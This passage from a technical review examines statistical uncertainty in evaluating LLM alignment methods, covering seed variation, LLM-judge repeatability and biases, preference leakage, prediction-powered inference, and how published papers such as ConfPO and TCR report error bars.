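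At 7 billion parameters the order reversed, with SimPO first at 85.8%, then DPO at 83.9%, IPO at 81.4% and KTO at 80.2%. Li trained these models with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights. Each method had at most two runs, and the bug made repeated runs identical, so each score represents a single run. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO has a z of 1.4 if the two models' scores are independent and 2.0 if their correlation is 0.5. Neither value accounts for seed variation.

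Much of the reversal comes from answer formatting. The main score requires the final answer in a set format. When the checker accepted an answer in any recognizable form, SimPO fell to 81.0%, behind DPO (85.0%), IPO (83.1%) and KTO (82.5%). The experiments therefore support Li's warning that rankings can change with model size and the scoring rule, but they don't show that SimPO makes a 7-billion-parameter model better at mathematics.

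### Many settings or a few seeds

A study can include many training runs without measuring seed variation. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs, using over 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. The researchers used the runs to search grids with three values for each of three hyperparameters, then picked the best runs for evaluation. Results across such a grid differ because of both the hyperparameters and chance, so their spread can't show how much the results would vary if the same hyperparameters were used to train again.

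For their final win rates, Spangher and colleagues compare each algorithm's model with the SFT model on 200 prompts, with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model as the judge. They chose 200 through a standard calculation for 80% power. Near a win rate of 50%, a test with 200 prompts can detect a difference of about 10 percentage points from the SFT model. A gap between two algorithms would need to be about as large to be detected, even in a paired test with a correlation of 0.5. Spangher and colleagues name a leading group that includes IPO, DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE. With this much data, that group is easier to justify than a ranking within it.

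Other researchers repeat the training only once. In *CaveBench*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3.5-9B to a test of physical reasoning from images and trained SimPO and KTO with two seeds each. On the 200 questions that require identifying four events in order, KTO scored 35.0% with one seed and 41.5% with the other. On the six-event questions, SimPO's two-seed average was only 1.3 points above DPO's 30.5%, much less than the 6.5-point gap between the two KTO runs on the four-event questions.

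The 6.5-point change shows how far a reported score can move when researchers train the same method again. It amounts to 13 of 200 questions, and two equally capable models could easily differ by that much on a test this small, so the result doesn't prove that one KTO run was better overall.

Two runs also give almost no information about the size of seed variation. The estimated standard deviation for KTO is 4.6 points, but its 95% interval runs from about 2 points to more than 100. A t-interval for KTO's average score would be 38.25% ± 41 points. Three runs would reduce the t multiplier from 12.7 to 4.3, and five would reduce it to 2.8.

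### What more answers per prompt can gain

Sampling several answers from an existing model takes much less compute than retraining it. Miller calculates the reduction in variance for the earlier example of evenly spread chances of success, in which differences between answers to the same question account for two-thirds of the variance. With K answers per question, the total variance is (1 + 2/K)/3 of its original value. Two answers cut it by a third, four by a half and six by five-ninths, but the reduction can't exceed two-thirds however many answers are sampled.

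Averaging repeated answers helps more in a paired comparison, because pairing already cancels the variation between questions that the methods share, and more of the remaining noise comes from the answers. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that paired comparisons usually had more prediction noise (variation between repeated answers) than data noise (variation between questions). On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models that each solve about half the problems has a standard error of about 6 points. Pairing reduces this to 4, and averaging many answers reduces it further to between 1 and 2.

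In another of Wang's examples, two training procedures started from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. With one answer per problem, the difference between their scores had a z of 1.7. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints from each training run raised z to 3.5. This is strong evidence that one run went better than the other on problems of this kind, but consecutive checkpoints share a seed, so they can't replace separate training runs.

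All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers. It is less certain that prediction noise is as dominant in judged win rates, but there is evidence that it is large. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training models to write research reports, GPT-4.1 answered 900 questions from HealthBench, a medical test, in two runs. The judge's scores for the two answers to a question differed by 17.1 points on average. If differences of that size were independent across questions, they would change the overall score by about 0.7 points between runs. When GPT-4.1 judged one set of answers twice, the overall score changed by only 0.16 points.

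Kaplan reached a similar conclusion in tests of model behavior by comparing two independent samples of answers from the same model, which the paper calls a null test. Any difference between the samples must be noise. Most of the noise came from the model's own variability, and asking more questions would have improved precision more than using a better judge. The same idea would work for training. A team could train a model with DPO twice and compare the two results as if they came from different methods, which would show how large a gap can arise when the method is the same.

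Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model's answers less random and takes less computation than averaging repeated answers, but Miller advises against it. In the example of true-or-false questions where the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature zero turns every chance into either 0 or 1. The prediction noise disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is no smaller and averaging can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature may also change the model's average score.

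### How repeatable the judge is

Some of a judge's verdicts change between repeated evaluations even at temperature zero, although many researchers use that setting expecting the same verdict every time. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of models as judges of safety, measured these changes by repeating evaluations at this setting. The table also includes overall scores from *DR Tulu* and from *TextEditBench* (2025), a benchmark for editing text in images.

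| Judge | Task | Verdicts that changed | Change in overall score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Choosing the safer answer | 5.7% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | Choosing the safer answer | 3.1% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Choosing the safer answer | 1.6% | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | Rating edited images, three runs | not reported | rarely above 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Three question-answering tests | not reported | 0.16 to 1.34 |

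Win rates change less than verdicts because changes in opposite directions cancel. If 5.7% of verdicts change on 805 prompts, that is about 46 verdicts. If each is equally likely to go either way, the net change has a standard deviation of √46, or 6.8 verdicts, which is 0.84 points of win rate. This is smaller than a standard error of 1.5 points, which already includes the judge's random variation, but it could still reverse the order of two methods half a point apart.

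Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested the benchmarks by having ten models' answers judged ten times each. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed 5.3% of its verdicts on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9% on Arena-Hard, mostly in close comparisons. Among comparisons where the verdict ever changed, about 40% of repeated verdicts disagreed, which implies that roughly one comparison in eight had an unstable verdict. Even so, no model switched between beating the baseline overall and losing to it, and the sets of top models stayed the same in all ten runs.

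Four to six of the nine pairs of neighboring models were not statistically separable under this judge. Ayyagari attributes that mainly to the limited number of prompts, which is consistent with the small verdict term in the numerical example. Money is therefore better spent on new prompts or answers than on repeated verdicts.

Repeatability depends on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. With the two Sonnet judges in the study, the top three or top five models changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. Small differences in the order of calculations on shared servers may explain the changes, but the study did not isolate a cause. Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times and publishing the rate of changed verdicts, though a low rate does not show that the verdicts are correct.

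### Variation from the choice of judge and its instructions

The choice of judge, like a training seed, affects every prompt together. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates how much evaluations would vary if researchers had picked other judges or worded the instructions differently. In tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than errors that include these choices, so the full error was about two to three times the reported one. Kaplan cites an earlier figure of 40% to 60% for this gap.

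The safety test used three judges to rate 141 answers. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Variation between repetitions of the same judgment accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges with three versions of the instructions cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding more versions and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

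More data can make an interval less reliable when the interval leaves out a source of variation, such as the choice of judge or the wording of its instructions. In simulations based on votes from Chatbot Arena, Messing built ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge with one set of instructions, then checked whether they contained the average over three judges and five sets. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the intervals had narrowed around the result for one judge and one wording.

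These larger errors don't apply directly to the difference between two alignment methods. A generally lenient judge raises both methods' scores, and most of that effect cancels in the difference. The difference shifts when a judge favors one method over the other. Messing's model does not estimate this interaction between the judge and the model under test, so multiplying the error of a DPO–IPO comparison by two or three would be unjustified. Researchers can measure the interaction by having a second judge score the same answers from both methods and checking how much the gap changes.

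## Errors of the judge that the interval leaves out

A 95% interval around a win rate shows how precisely a benchmark has measured one judge's preferences. It does not account for cases where people would prefer a different answer from the one the judge chose. Random variation in the judge's verdicts largely averages out over many prompts, but a bias, such as a preference for bulleted lists, pushes verdicts in the same direction wherever it applies, so adding prompts does not remove it.

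### How judge errors change a gap

Suppose people would prefer a method's answer to the baseline's on a share p of the prompts. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it picks the method's answer when people would. Its specificity, c, is the probability that it picks the baseline's answer when people would. The judged win rates of methods A and B are then:

q_A = (1 − c_A) + (s_A + c_A − 1) × p_A

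q_B = (1 − c_B) + (s_B + c_B − 1) × p_B

If the judge has the same error rates for both methods, the constants cancel and the judged gap is (s + c − 1) times the true one. With s and c both 0.85, a true gap of 4 points (29% against 25%) shrinks to 2.8. These shared errors don't create a false difference between equally good methods, but they do reduce the test's power. At win rates near 25%, the test would need about 2.4 times as many prompts to detect the same true gap as it would with an error-free judge, if the correlation between the methods' scores stays the same.

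Errors that differ between methods are more harmful. Suppose people would prefer each method's answers on 25% of prompts, but B's neater formatting lowers the judge's specificity for B from 0.85 to 0.81. The judged win rates are then 32.5% for A and 35.5% for B, a 3-point gap between equally good methods. If A were truly 2 points better, B would still lead by 1.6 points. When the methods are equally good, a paired test with r = 0.5 gives a z of 1.8 on 805 prompts and 5.7 on 8,050, so adding prompts makes the false lead more statistically significant without reducing it.

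### Agreement with people

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons and people agreed with each other on 81%. If people's disagreements are independent noise around a common view, each person matches that view about 89% of the time and GPT-4 about 94%. At that rate, GPT-4 would depart from the common view on about 45 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. A 2-point gap between methods is only 16 prompts, so errors that favor one method could create or hide it.

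Other studies report much higher or lower agreement, often measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.907 between its judge and human experts. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges evaluate 4,000 pairs of answers on which Chatbot Arena users had voted, and the median kappa was 0.22. Each pair had only one vote, from a member of the public, so part of this low figure is noise in the votes. Three judges from different companies all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the pairs where none of them called a tie, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. Either the judges share biases or some voters made unusual choices, and one vote per pair is not enough to tell which.

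### Position, self-preference, length and style

Han and Kim showed each judge every pair in both orders, and 78.5% to 89.4% of the outcomes stayed the same. Some of the changes are ordinary noise, and the rest are position bias. AlpacaEval shuffles the order of the answers, so position bias favors no method on average, but it still shrinks the gaps in win rate. If a judge chose by position alone on 10% of prompts, every gap would be 10% smaller.

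Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers more than people do. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found the largest effect in GPT-4. GPT-4's rate of agreement with people was 52 percentage points higher when they preferred its answer than when they preferred the other answer. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compared verdicts with both human labels and six control judges. GPT-4o mini favored its own answers by 10.0 points (95% interval 8.4 to 11.5), and GPT-5 favored GPT-4o mini's answers by 5.3 (3.9 to 6.7).

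On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both baseline and judge, so self-preference lowers the score of every method. The methods mostly share this error, but it favors a method that trains its model to write more like GPT-4 than other methods do.

Length and style biases vary by judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five models and measured a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favor of formatted text over plain prose, while position bias was at most 0.04. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers (0.24 to 0.44), Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). AlpacaEval's length control does not adjust for style. Answers with no useful content have also scored high on AlpacaEval.

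### The same answers under different judges

Dubois and colleagues had three judges score five models on AlpacaEval against GPT-4 Turbo. All three ranked the models in the same order, but the gaps between models differed greatly from judge to judge. The table shows the length-controlled (LC) win rates of two models, with z calculated from binomial errors, assuming the scores are independent.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | Gap (points) | z |
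|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 15.1 | 6.4 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Only two of the three judges separate these models. Mistral Large scored itself much higher than the other judges did, which accounts for most of the narrow gap.

When models are more closely matched, their order can change too. Han and Kim ranked nine models by each judge's verdicts and compared each ranking with the human voters' ranking using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. In 23 pairs of models, the human votes significantly favored one model. The last column shows how many of these pairs also had a significant winner under the judge, and how often that winner was the model the voters favored.

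| Judge | Kappa | Kendall's tau | Significant results that match the voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

Half of GPT-6 Luna's significant results had a different winner from the one human voters chose, possibly because that judge ran with reasoning turned off. The two best judges needed only 25 verdicts to match the voters' choice reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs, fewer than human votes often needed. GPT-6 Luna failed to do so on 16 pairs at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on eight and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on six. Disagreeing with voters doesn't necessarily make a judge wrong, and the larger models may simply have applied stricter criteria.

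The judges did not consistently favor their own company's models. Flash-Lite scored Google's models 15.5 points higher than voters did, but Haiku scored Anthropic's 10.4 points lower and GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's 24.5 points higher.

Repeating a comparison with a second judge can reveal a bad judge, but agreement between the two doesn't prove that the result is right. When Han and Kim required GPT-6 Luna to agree with a second judge, 15 of the 23 pairs had no conclusion, and seven of the eight remaining conclusions were right. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite didn't help, because their one wrong answer was the same. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) ran a similar check with twelve judges. Han and Kim report that even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

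### When GPT-4 labels the training data

Gorbatovski and colleagues, like many others, train on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference pairs are based on GPT-4's ratings. Training on these pairs teaches a model to produce what GPT-4 rates highly, including what it favors because of its biases, and a GPT-4 judge then scores the model's responses with similar biases. A higher win rate may mean that a method has made the model more helpful, or that it has fitted the model more closely to GPT-4's biases.

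In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge favors models trained on its own answers. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B on answers from different teacher models, then had the teachers judge the copies against each other. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two judges. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as teachers, the score averaged 23.6% over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, but with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 it was about zero.

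In the DPO version, which is closer to UltraFeedback, the teachers only labeled which of two answers was better, and the leakage score fell to 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2. If the two models are equally good, 2.7% means that each judge gives its own student a win rate of about 51.4%, so the two judges' results differ by 2.7 points. An effect of that size could well be chance on 805 prompts, but it is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

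Switching to a newer judge from the same company doesn't fully solve the problem. In the fine-tuning experiment, judges from the same series as the teachers still produced a leakage score of 8.9%. The judges did no better than chance at identifying their students' answers, whereas a small trained classifier identified the source 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Judges therefore seem to respond to a familiar style without identifying its source.

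Methods trained on the same labels share much of this bias, so it partly cancels when researchers compare them. The rest depends on how closely each method fits the labels. A win-rate table from such an experiment is good evidence about which method best learns GPT-4's preferences, but weaker evidence about which one users would prefer.

### False positives from raw judge scores

Arawjo simulated comparisons in which people would see no difference between conditions but the judge had a bias. Ordinary tests on the judge's scores found false differences far too often, even when the judge agreed well with people. On rating scales, the risk was highest when common agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to normal only above 0.99. On yes-or-no data, higher kappa reduced the risk, but a kappa of 0.81 still gave a false-positive rate of about 37% instead of 5%. This is probably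 because a judge with little random noise produces small standard errors, so a bias of a given size reaches significance more easily. These rates depend on the biases Arawjo chose to simulate, so they don't show how many published results are wrong.

A test on real data showed the same problem. Six models scored 860 essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed with human ratings at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained human raters' scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47).

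### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of judge scores. To compare two methods, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Have the judge compare both methods with the baseline on all N prompts, and record the paired difference d_i on each prompt.
2. Draw n of the prompts at random and have people judge the same answers. This gives a human difference h_i for each of these prompts.
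3. Average h_i − d_i over the n prompts, which estimates the judge's error in the difference.
4. Add this correction to the judge's average difference over all N prompts.
5. Widen the interval to include the uncertainty of the correction:

SE² = Var(h)/N + Var(h − d) × (1/n − 1/N)

The first term is the error that would remain if people labeled all N prompts. The second is the extra error from measuring the judge's mistakes on only n of them.

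Suppose the judge puts A ahead of B by 4.0 points on 805 prompts, with a paired standard error of 1.53. The z-statistic is 2.6 and the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 7.0. People then label 200 prompts. On these, A leads by 4.5 points according to the judge and by 1.0 according to people. The correction is therefore −3.5 points, which reduces the original lead from 4.0 points to 0.5.

If the human and judge differences each have a variance of 0.1875 and their correlation is 0.65, the new standard error is 2.7 points and the interval runs from −4.8 to 5.8. The significant lead in the judge's results has disappeared, but the data are still compatible with a real lead of 4 points.

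The 200 human labels alone would have given a standard error of 3.1 points, so the judge's scores helped only modestly. A refined version of PPI gives the judge less weight when it is less accurate. The number of human labels that its result is worth is:

n_eff = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores, which in this case are paired differences. With ρ = 0.65, the 200 human labels combined with the judge's scores give as precise an estimate as 293 human labels alone. With ρ = 0.22, they would be equivalent to only 208. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge when ρ² is below 0.2.

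PPI corrects even biases that nobody has identified, but only if the labeled prompts are a random sample. The analyst must also tune the judge on other data, because tuning it on the labeled prompts would hide its errors. In the essay example, the corrected test with 30 labels per topic gave p = 0.31. Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the test found a difference 5.0% of the time.

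Detecting small gaps with this method still takes many human labels. Even with unlimited judge verdicts and ρ = 0.65, people would have to label about 2,100 prompts to detect a 2-point gap near a 25% win rate in a paired test, compared with 3,680 without a judge. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that bias correction can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates. GPT-4 is probably more accurate than the small models in most alignment papers, so this limit may not apply to those papers.

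### Modeling the judge's errors directly

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the sensitivity and specificity model above to test whether an LLM's failure rate is below a limit. People label a small sample to estimate how often the judge flags bad answers and how often it flags good ones. The analyst converts the limit into the failure rate the judge would report at that limit, then makes this threshold stricter to allow for errors in the estimates.

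For example, if the limit on bad answers is 25% and a judge flags 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, the judge would flag 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 30% of answers at the limit. With 10,000 judged answers and perfectly known error rates, the model would pass a test at the 5% significance level if the judge flagged fewer than 29.2%. If the error rates are instead estimated from 100 human-labeled answers, 25 of them bad, the threshold falls to 25.0%. Almost all of the added strictness comes from the small human sample, so more judge verdicts would hardly help.

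In Feng and colleagues' experiments, PPI usually had more power than their own method, but theirs shows what kind of errors the judge makes. It covers pass-or-fail rates for one model. Extending it to a gap between two alignment methods would require estimating the judge's error rates separately for each alignment method, because assuming equal rates would ignore the bias that matters most.

### Whether a good ranking is enough

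Researchers comparing methods need the correct ranking more than exact win rates, and a stable bias that affects every method equally doesn't change the ranking. There is good evidence that judges can rank models well. AlpacaEval's length-controlled scores correlate strongly with Chatbot Arena's human votes, and in *LLMEval-Fair* the rankings from three judges had pairwise Spearman correlations of at least 0.847.

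These correlations mostly come from models that differ widely in quality. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding more varied systems can raise the correlation even if the judge can't distinguish the best ones. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tested how well LLM judges order models of similar quality. They ranked 18 models with various judges, and the best set-ups had Spearman correlations with Chatbot Arena above 0.9. They then kept only pairs with similar Arena ratings whose human intervals did not overlap. With GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval prompts, Kendall's tau fell by about 0.25 for pairs within roughly 40 rating points, which means the share of pairs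 in the wrong order rose by about one in eight.

A gap of forty rating points corresponds to a head-to-head win rate of 55.7%, or to scores of 25.0% and 29.6% against a common baseline. Many alignment methods differ by less than that. The human ranking is also uncertain at this scale. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes a study by researchers at MIT and IBM in which removing two of 57,477 Arena votes changed the top-ranked model.

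A judge's high correlation with true win rates across a leaderboard is weak evidence that it can rank methods 1 or 2 points apart. Suppose true win rates on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the judge's bias varies independently between models with a standard deviation of 3 points. With unlimited prompts, judged and true win rates would have a correlation of 0.99. Among methods whose true win rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation would be 0.32 with the same judge, and it would order two methods 2 points apart correctly only 68% of the time.

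Methods that share a starting model and training data probably write in similar styles, so the judge's bias may vary much less between them. If the standard deviation of the bias were 0.5 points, the correlation would be 0.89. The leaderboard correlation would be close to 1 in either case, so researchers need human labels on the methods' own answers to measure how much the bias varies.

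## How published tables and leaderboards report uncertainty

Most readers of a results table see one score per method and perhaps an error estimate. They have no access to human labels, repeated training runs or verdicts on single prompts. The seven papers compared here, from 2024 to 2026, all print exact scores but handle uncertainty differently. They are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each practice is.

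Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) propose *ConfPO*, a variant of SimPO (2024) that trains only on tokens to which the model assigns a below-average probability. They also retrained SimPO on four models, and the table uses those scores for SimPO. TCR (Thinking Checklist Reward) is the reasoning reward that Liu and colleagues added to DAPO. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) is about supervised fine-tuning instead. In its method, one model writes an instruction to match a web text and another rewrites the text as an answer.

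| Method | Scores compared | Prompts | Lead over runner-up (points) | Approximate z | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO (2024) | LC, four models | 805 | 0.9 to 5.9 | 0.4 to 2.8 | standard errors in an appendix |
| Rewritten web text (2024) | raw, two model sizes | 805 | 0.2 and 3.2 | 0.1 and 2.1 | none |
| AlphaPO (2025) | LC, two models | 805 | 3.3 and 3.3 | 1.3 and 1.4 | standard errors of the raw win rate |
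| ConfPO (2025) | LC, four models | 805 | 0.3 to 2.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | standard errors in an appendix |
| APO-hinge-zero (2025) | LC, one model | 805 | 0.7 | 0.4 | one rough figure for all methods |
| Eight-method study (2026) | LC, two Llama models | 805 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.0 and 0.1 | standard error beside each score |
| TCR (2026) | LC, five models | 805 | 0.0 to 1.5 | 0.0 to 0.9 | none |
| TCR (2026) | direct comparison with DAPO, five models | 480 | 6.3 to 9.6 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 95% intervals for the gain |

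In every row but the last, z is calculated from the binomial formula on the assumption that the two scores are independent. Only two of these 20 leads have a z above 1.96: SimPO's on the Mistral 7B base model, and the rewritten web text's on a 70-billion-parameter model. If the two scores in each comparison had a correlation of 0.5, each z would be 1.4 times as large. AlphaPO's two leads would then be close to 1.96, or above it if z were calculated with the smaller standard errors in its paper, but no other lead now below 1.96 would reach it.

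Comparing a method with the runner-up is a demanding standard because it tests whether the method is the best in its table. Many users only want to know whether a method improves on DPO. ConfPO's LC win rate is 2.9 to 10.8 points higher than DPO's, with z between 1.2 and 5.2.

### ConfPO and its appendix

The SimPO paper and the ConfPO paper by Yoon and colleagues both give their standard errors in an appendix. The main ConfPO table has only scores, and Yoon and colleagues conclude from it that ConfPO improves on SimPO for every model. The appendix has one error column for AlpacaEval 2, which is labeled "STD" but contains standard errors of the raw win rate, with values of 1.6 or 1.7 for ConfPO. ConfPO's average lead over SimPO in length-controlled (LC) win rate across the four models is 1.4 points. This gives a z of about 1.2 if all the scores are independent, or 1.7 if the two methods'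 scores on each model have a correlation of 0.5.

The one clear difference in raw win rate is on the Llama 3 8B base model, where ConfPO leads SimPO by 7.0 points (z = 3.1). However, ConfPO's answers there average 2,885 characters, compared with 1,901 for SimPO, and controlling for length reduces the lead to 1.3 points.

Tuning may also have favored ConfPO. Yoon and colleagues searched 18 combinations of β and the margin for their own method but retrained SimPO with its published settings. If all 18 combinations were equally good and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, picking the one with the best AlpacaEval score would add about 2 points. That is a worst case, but it is as large as the biggest LC lead.

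Other experiments in the paper support the idea better than the headline comparison does. Selecting tokens at random instead of by confidence lowered the LC win rate by 5.6 points on Mistral and 4.3 on Llama (z of 2.6 and 2.0). Adding confidence-based selection to DPO raised its score by 5.2 and 4.0 points (z of 2.6 and 1.8).

The appendix also gives 95% intervals for Arena-Hard, but some of them must be wrong. ConfPO has the same interval, 15.1% to 18.0%, on all four models, although its scores range from 16.9% to 32.8% and three of the four fall outside it. Across the whole table, 10 of 44 scores lie outside their own intervals.

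These errors obscure what may be ConfPO's best evidence that it outperforms SimPO. On the Mistral base model, ConfPO leads by 3.1 points on Arena-Hard (16.9% to 13.8%), but the printed intervals have identical limits for both scores. LMSYS's leaderboard has intervals of roughly ±1.3 to ±1.8 points for scores of that size, which would give the lead a z-score between 2.4 and 3.3.

### Intervals for the gain

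Liu and colleagues report no uncertainty for AlpacaEval 2, but they give intervals for a more useful comparison, between DAPO with and without TCR. GPT-4.1 compared the two sets of answers directly, with no third model as a baseline, on 480 prompts from three smaller test sets. The gain is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so a gain of 8 points means a win rate of 54%, counting ties as half.

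The intervals come from resampling the pooled prompts 10,000 times. The interval excludes zero for Qwen 2.5 3B (0.2 to 16.0), Qwen 2.5 7B (1.9 to 17.5) and Llama 3.2 3B (0.6 to 16.7). It includes zero for Llama 3.1 8B (−0.6 to 15.0) and DeepSeek 7B (−1.5 to 14.6).

The five gains differ by far less than their errors, and their intervals are nearly the same, so they do not support the conclusion that TCR works on three models and fails on two. None of the five would be significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires a z of 2.58. But all five are positive, and their average of 7.9 points has a z of about 4.4 if the comparisons are independent. The comparisons share prompts, however, and a correlation of 0.5 between the gains would lower the z to 2.5. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4.1 prefers the answers from TCR models on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro also preferred them for all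 five models on the smallest test set, which has 80 prompts.

A direct comparison like this can give more information about an improvement over one particular method than two AlpacaEval scores can, and the interval for the gain requires no assumption about correlation.

### Gaps without errors

*Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* reports that APO-hinge-zero improves on APO-Zero by 2.0 points in raw win rate and 1.4 points in LC win rate. The main table gives no uncertainties, but the text mentions a standard deviation of about 1.7. Both gains have a z-score of about 0.8. APO-Zero is not the runner-up on either metric. In raw win rate, another method, AOT, is only 0.1 points behind APO-hinge-zero.

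The runner-up on the LC score is the 0.5-billion-parameter starting model, before any preference training. APO-hinge-zero's raw lead over that model is 3.1 points, with a z of 1.3, or about 1.9 in a paired test at r = 0.5. The results therefore leave some doubt about whether any of the methods improved the model, yet the abstract says the objectives can "significantly enhance" alignment. Readers may take "significantly" to mean that the improvement passed a significance test, but the paper doesn't report one.

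Nguyen and colleagues were more cautious about AlpacaEval 2, placing their results in an appendix because the gaps between scores were not significant enough. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the model trained on their filtered and rewritten text had an LC win rate of 16.7%, against 18.4% for one trained on ShareGPT, a set of conversations that users shared. That gap has a z of 0.9, which supports their decision.

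They did not apply the same standard to the first AlpacaEval, which has an older baseline. In their main table for 7-billion-parameter models, their data leads the runner-up by 0.18 points (74.38% to 74.20%), and they write that it yields a better win rate than all the alternatives. The 3.2-point lead at 70 billion parameters is more convincing. Moving a benchmark to the appendix after seeing its results is also a form of selection, even when the reason is sound. Printing the scores from both benchmarks with intervals would show which benchmark separates the datasets.

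### Separability on Arena-Hard

LMSYS introduced Arena-Hard with a measure of how well a benchmark distinguishes models, called separability, which is the percentage of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is significant, so separability undercounts the pairs that a proper test would separate. LMSYS calculated it for 20 models, which form 190 pairs.

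LMSYS also scored each benchmark's agreement with human votes. For each pair of models that the human leaderboard separates, a benchmark gets +1 if it separates them in the same order, −1 if in the opposite order and 0 if it doesn't separate them. The third column below is the average of these scores. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the benchmark's predicted probabilities for which model people prefer, so lower is better.

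| Benchmark | Separability | Agreement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 22.6% (43 pairs) | 26.1% | 0.09 |
| AlpacaEval 2, LC | 83.2% (158 pairs) | 81.2% | 0.11 |
| Arena-Hard | 87.4% (166 pairs) | 89.1% | 0.07 |

MT-Bench ranks the models about as well as AlpacaEval does, with Spearman correlations of 0.91 for both, but its intervals are too wide to separate most pairs. Its Brier score is still better than AlpacaEval's because, according to LMSYS, the measure penalizes confident errors and MT-Bench tends to be underconfident. A benchmark can also have high separability with a poor judge. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo as Arena-Hard's judge, separability fell only to 83.7%, while agreement with people fell to 66.7%.

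Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs among 20 models, but the models' scores ranged from 8.6% to 82.6%, so most pairs were far apart. Six of the models scored between 22.8% and 24.8%, and the intervals overlap for all 15 pairs among them. Those 15 account for more than half of the 24 pairs that Arena-Hard failed to separate. The 87.4% figure therefore doesn't show an ability to distinguish models with small quality differences, which is how *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a paper on training methods, describes separability.

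Variants of one model are usually in the same position as those six. In the eight-method study, the four pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B. Scores at that level on the LMSYS leaderboard have intervals of about ±2 points. With intervals that wide, all four methods would overlap, so their separability would be zero.

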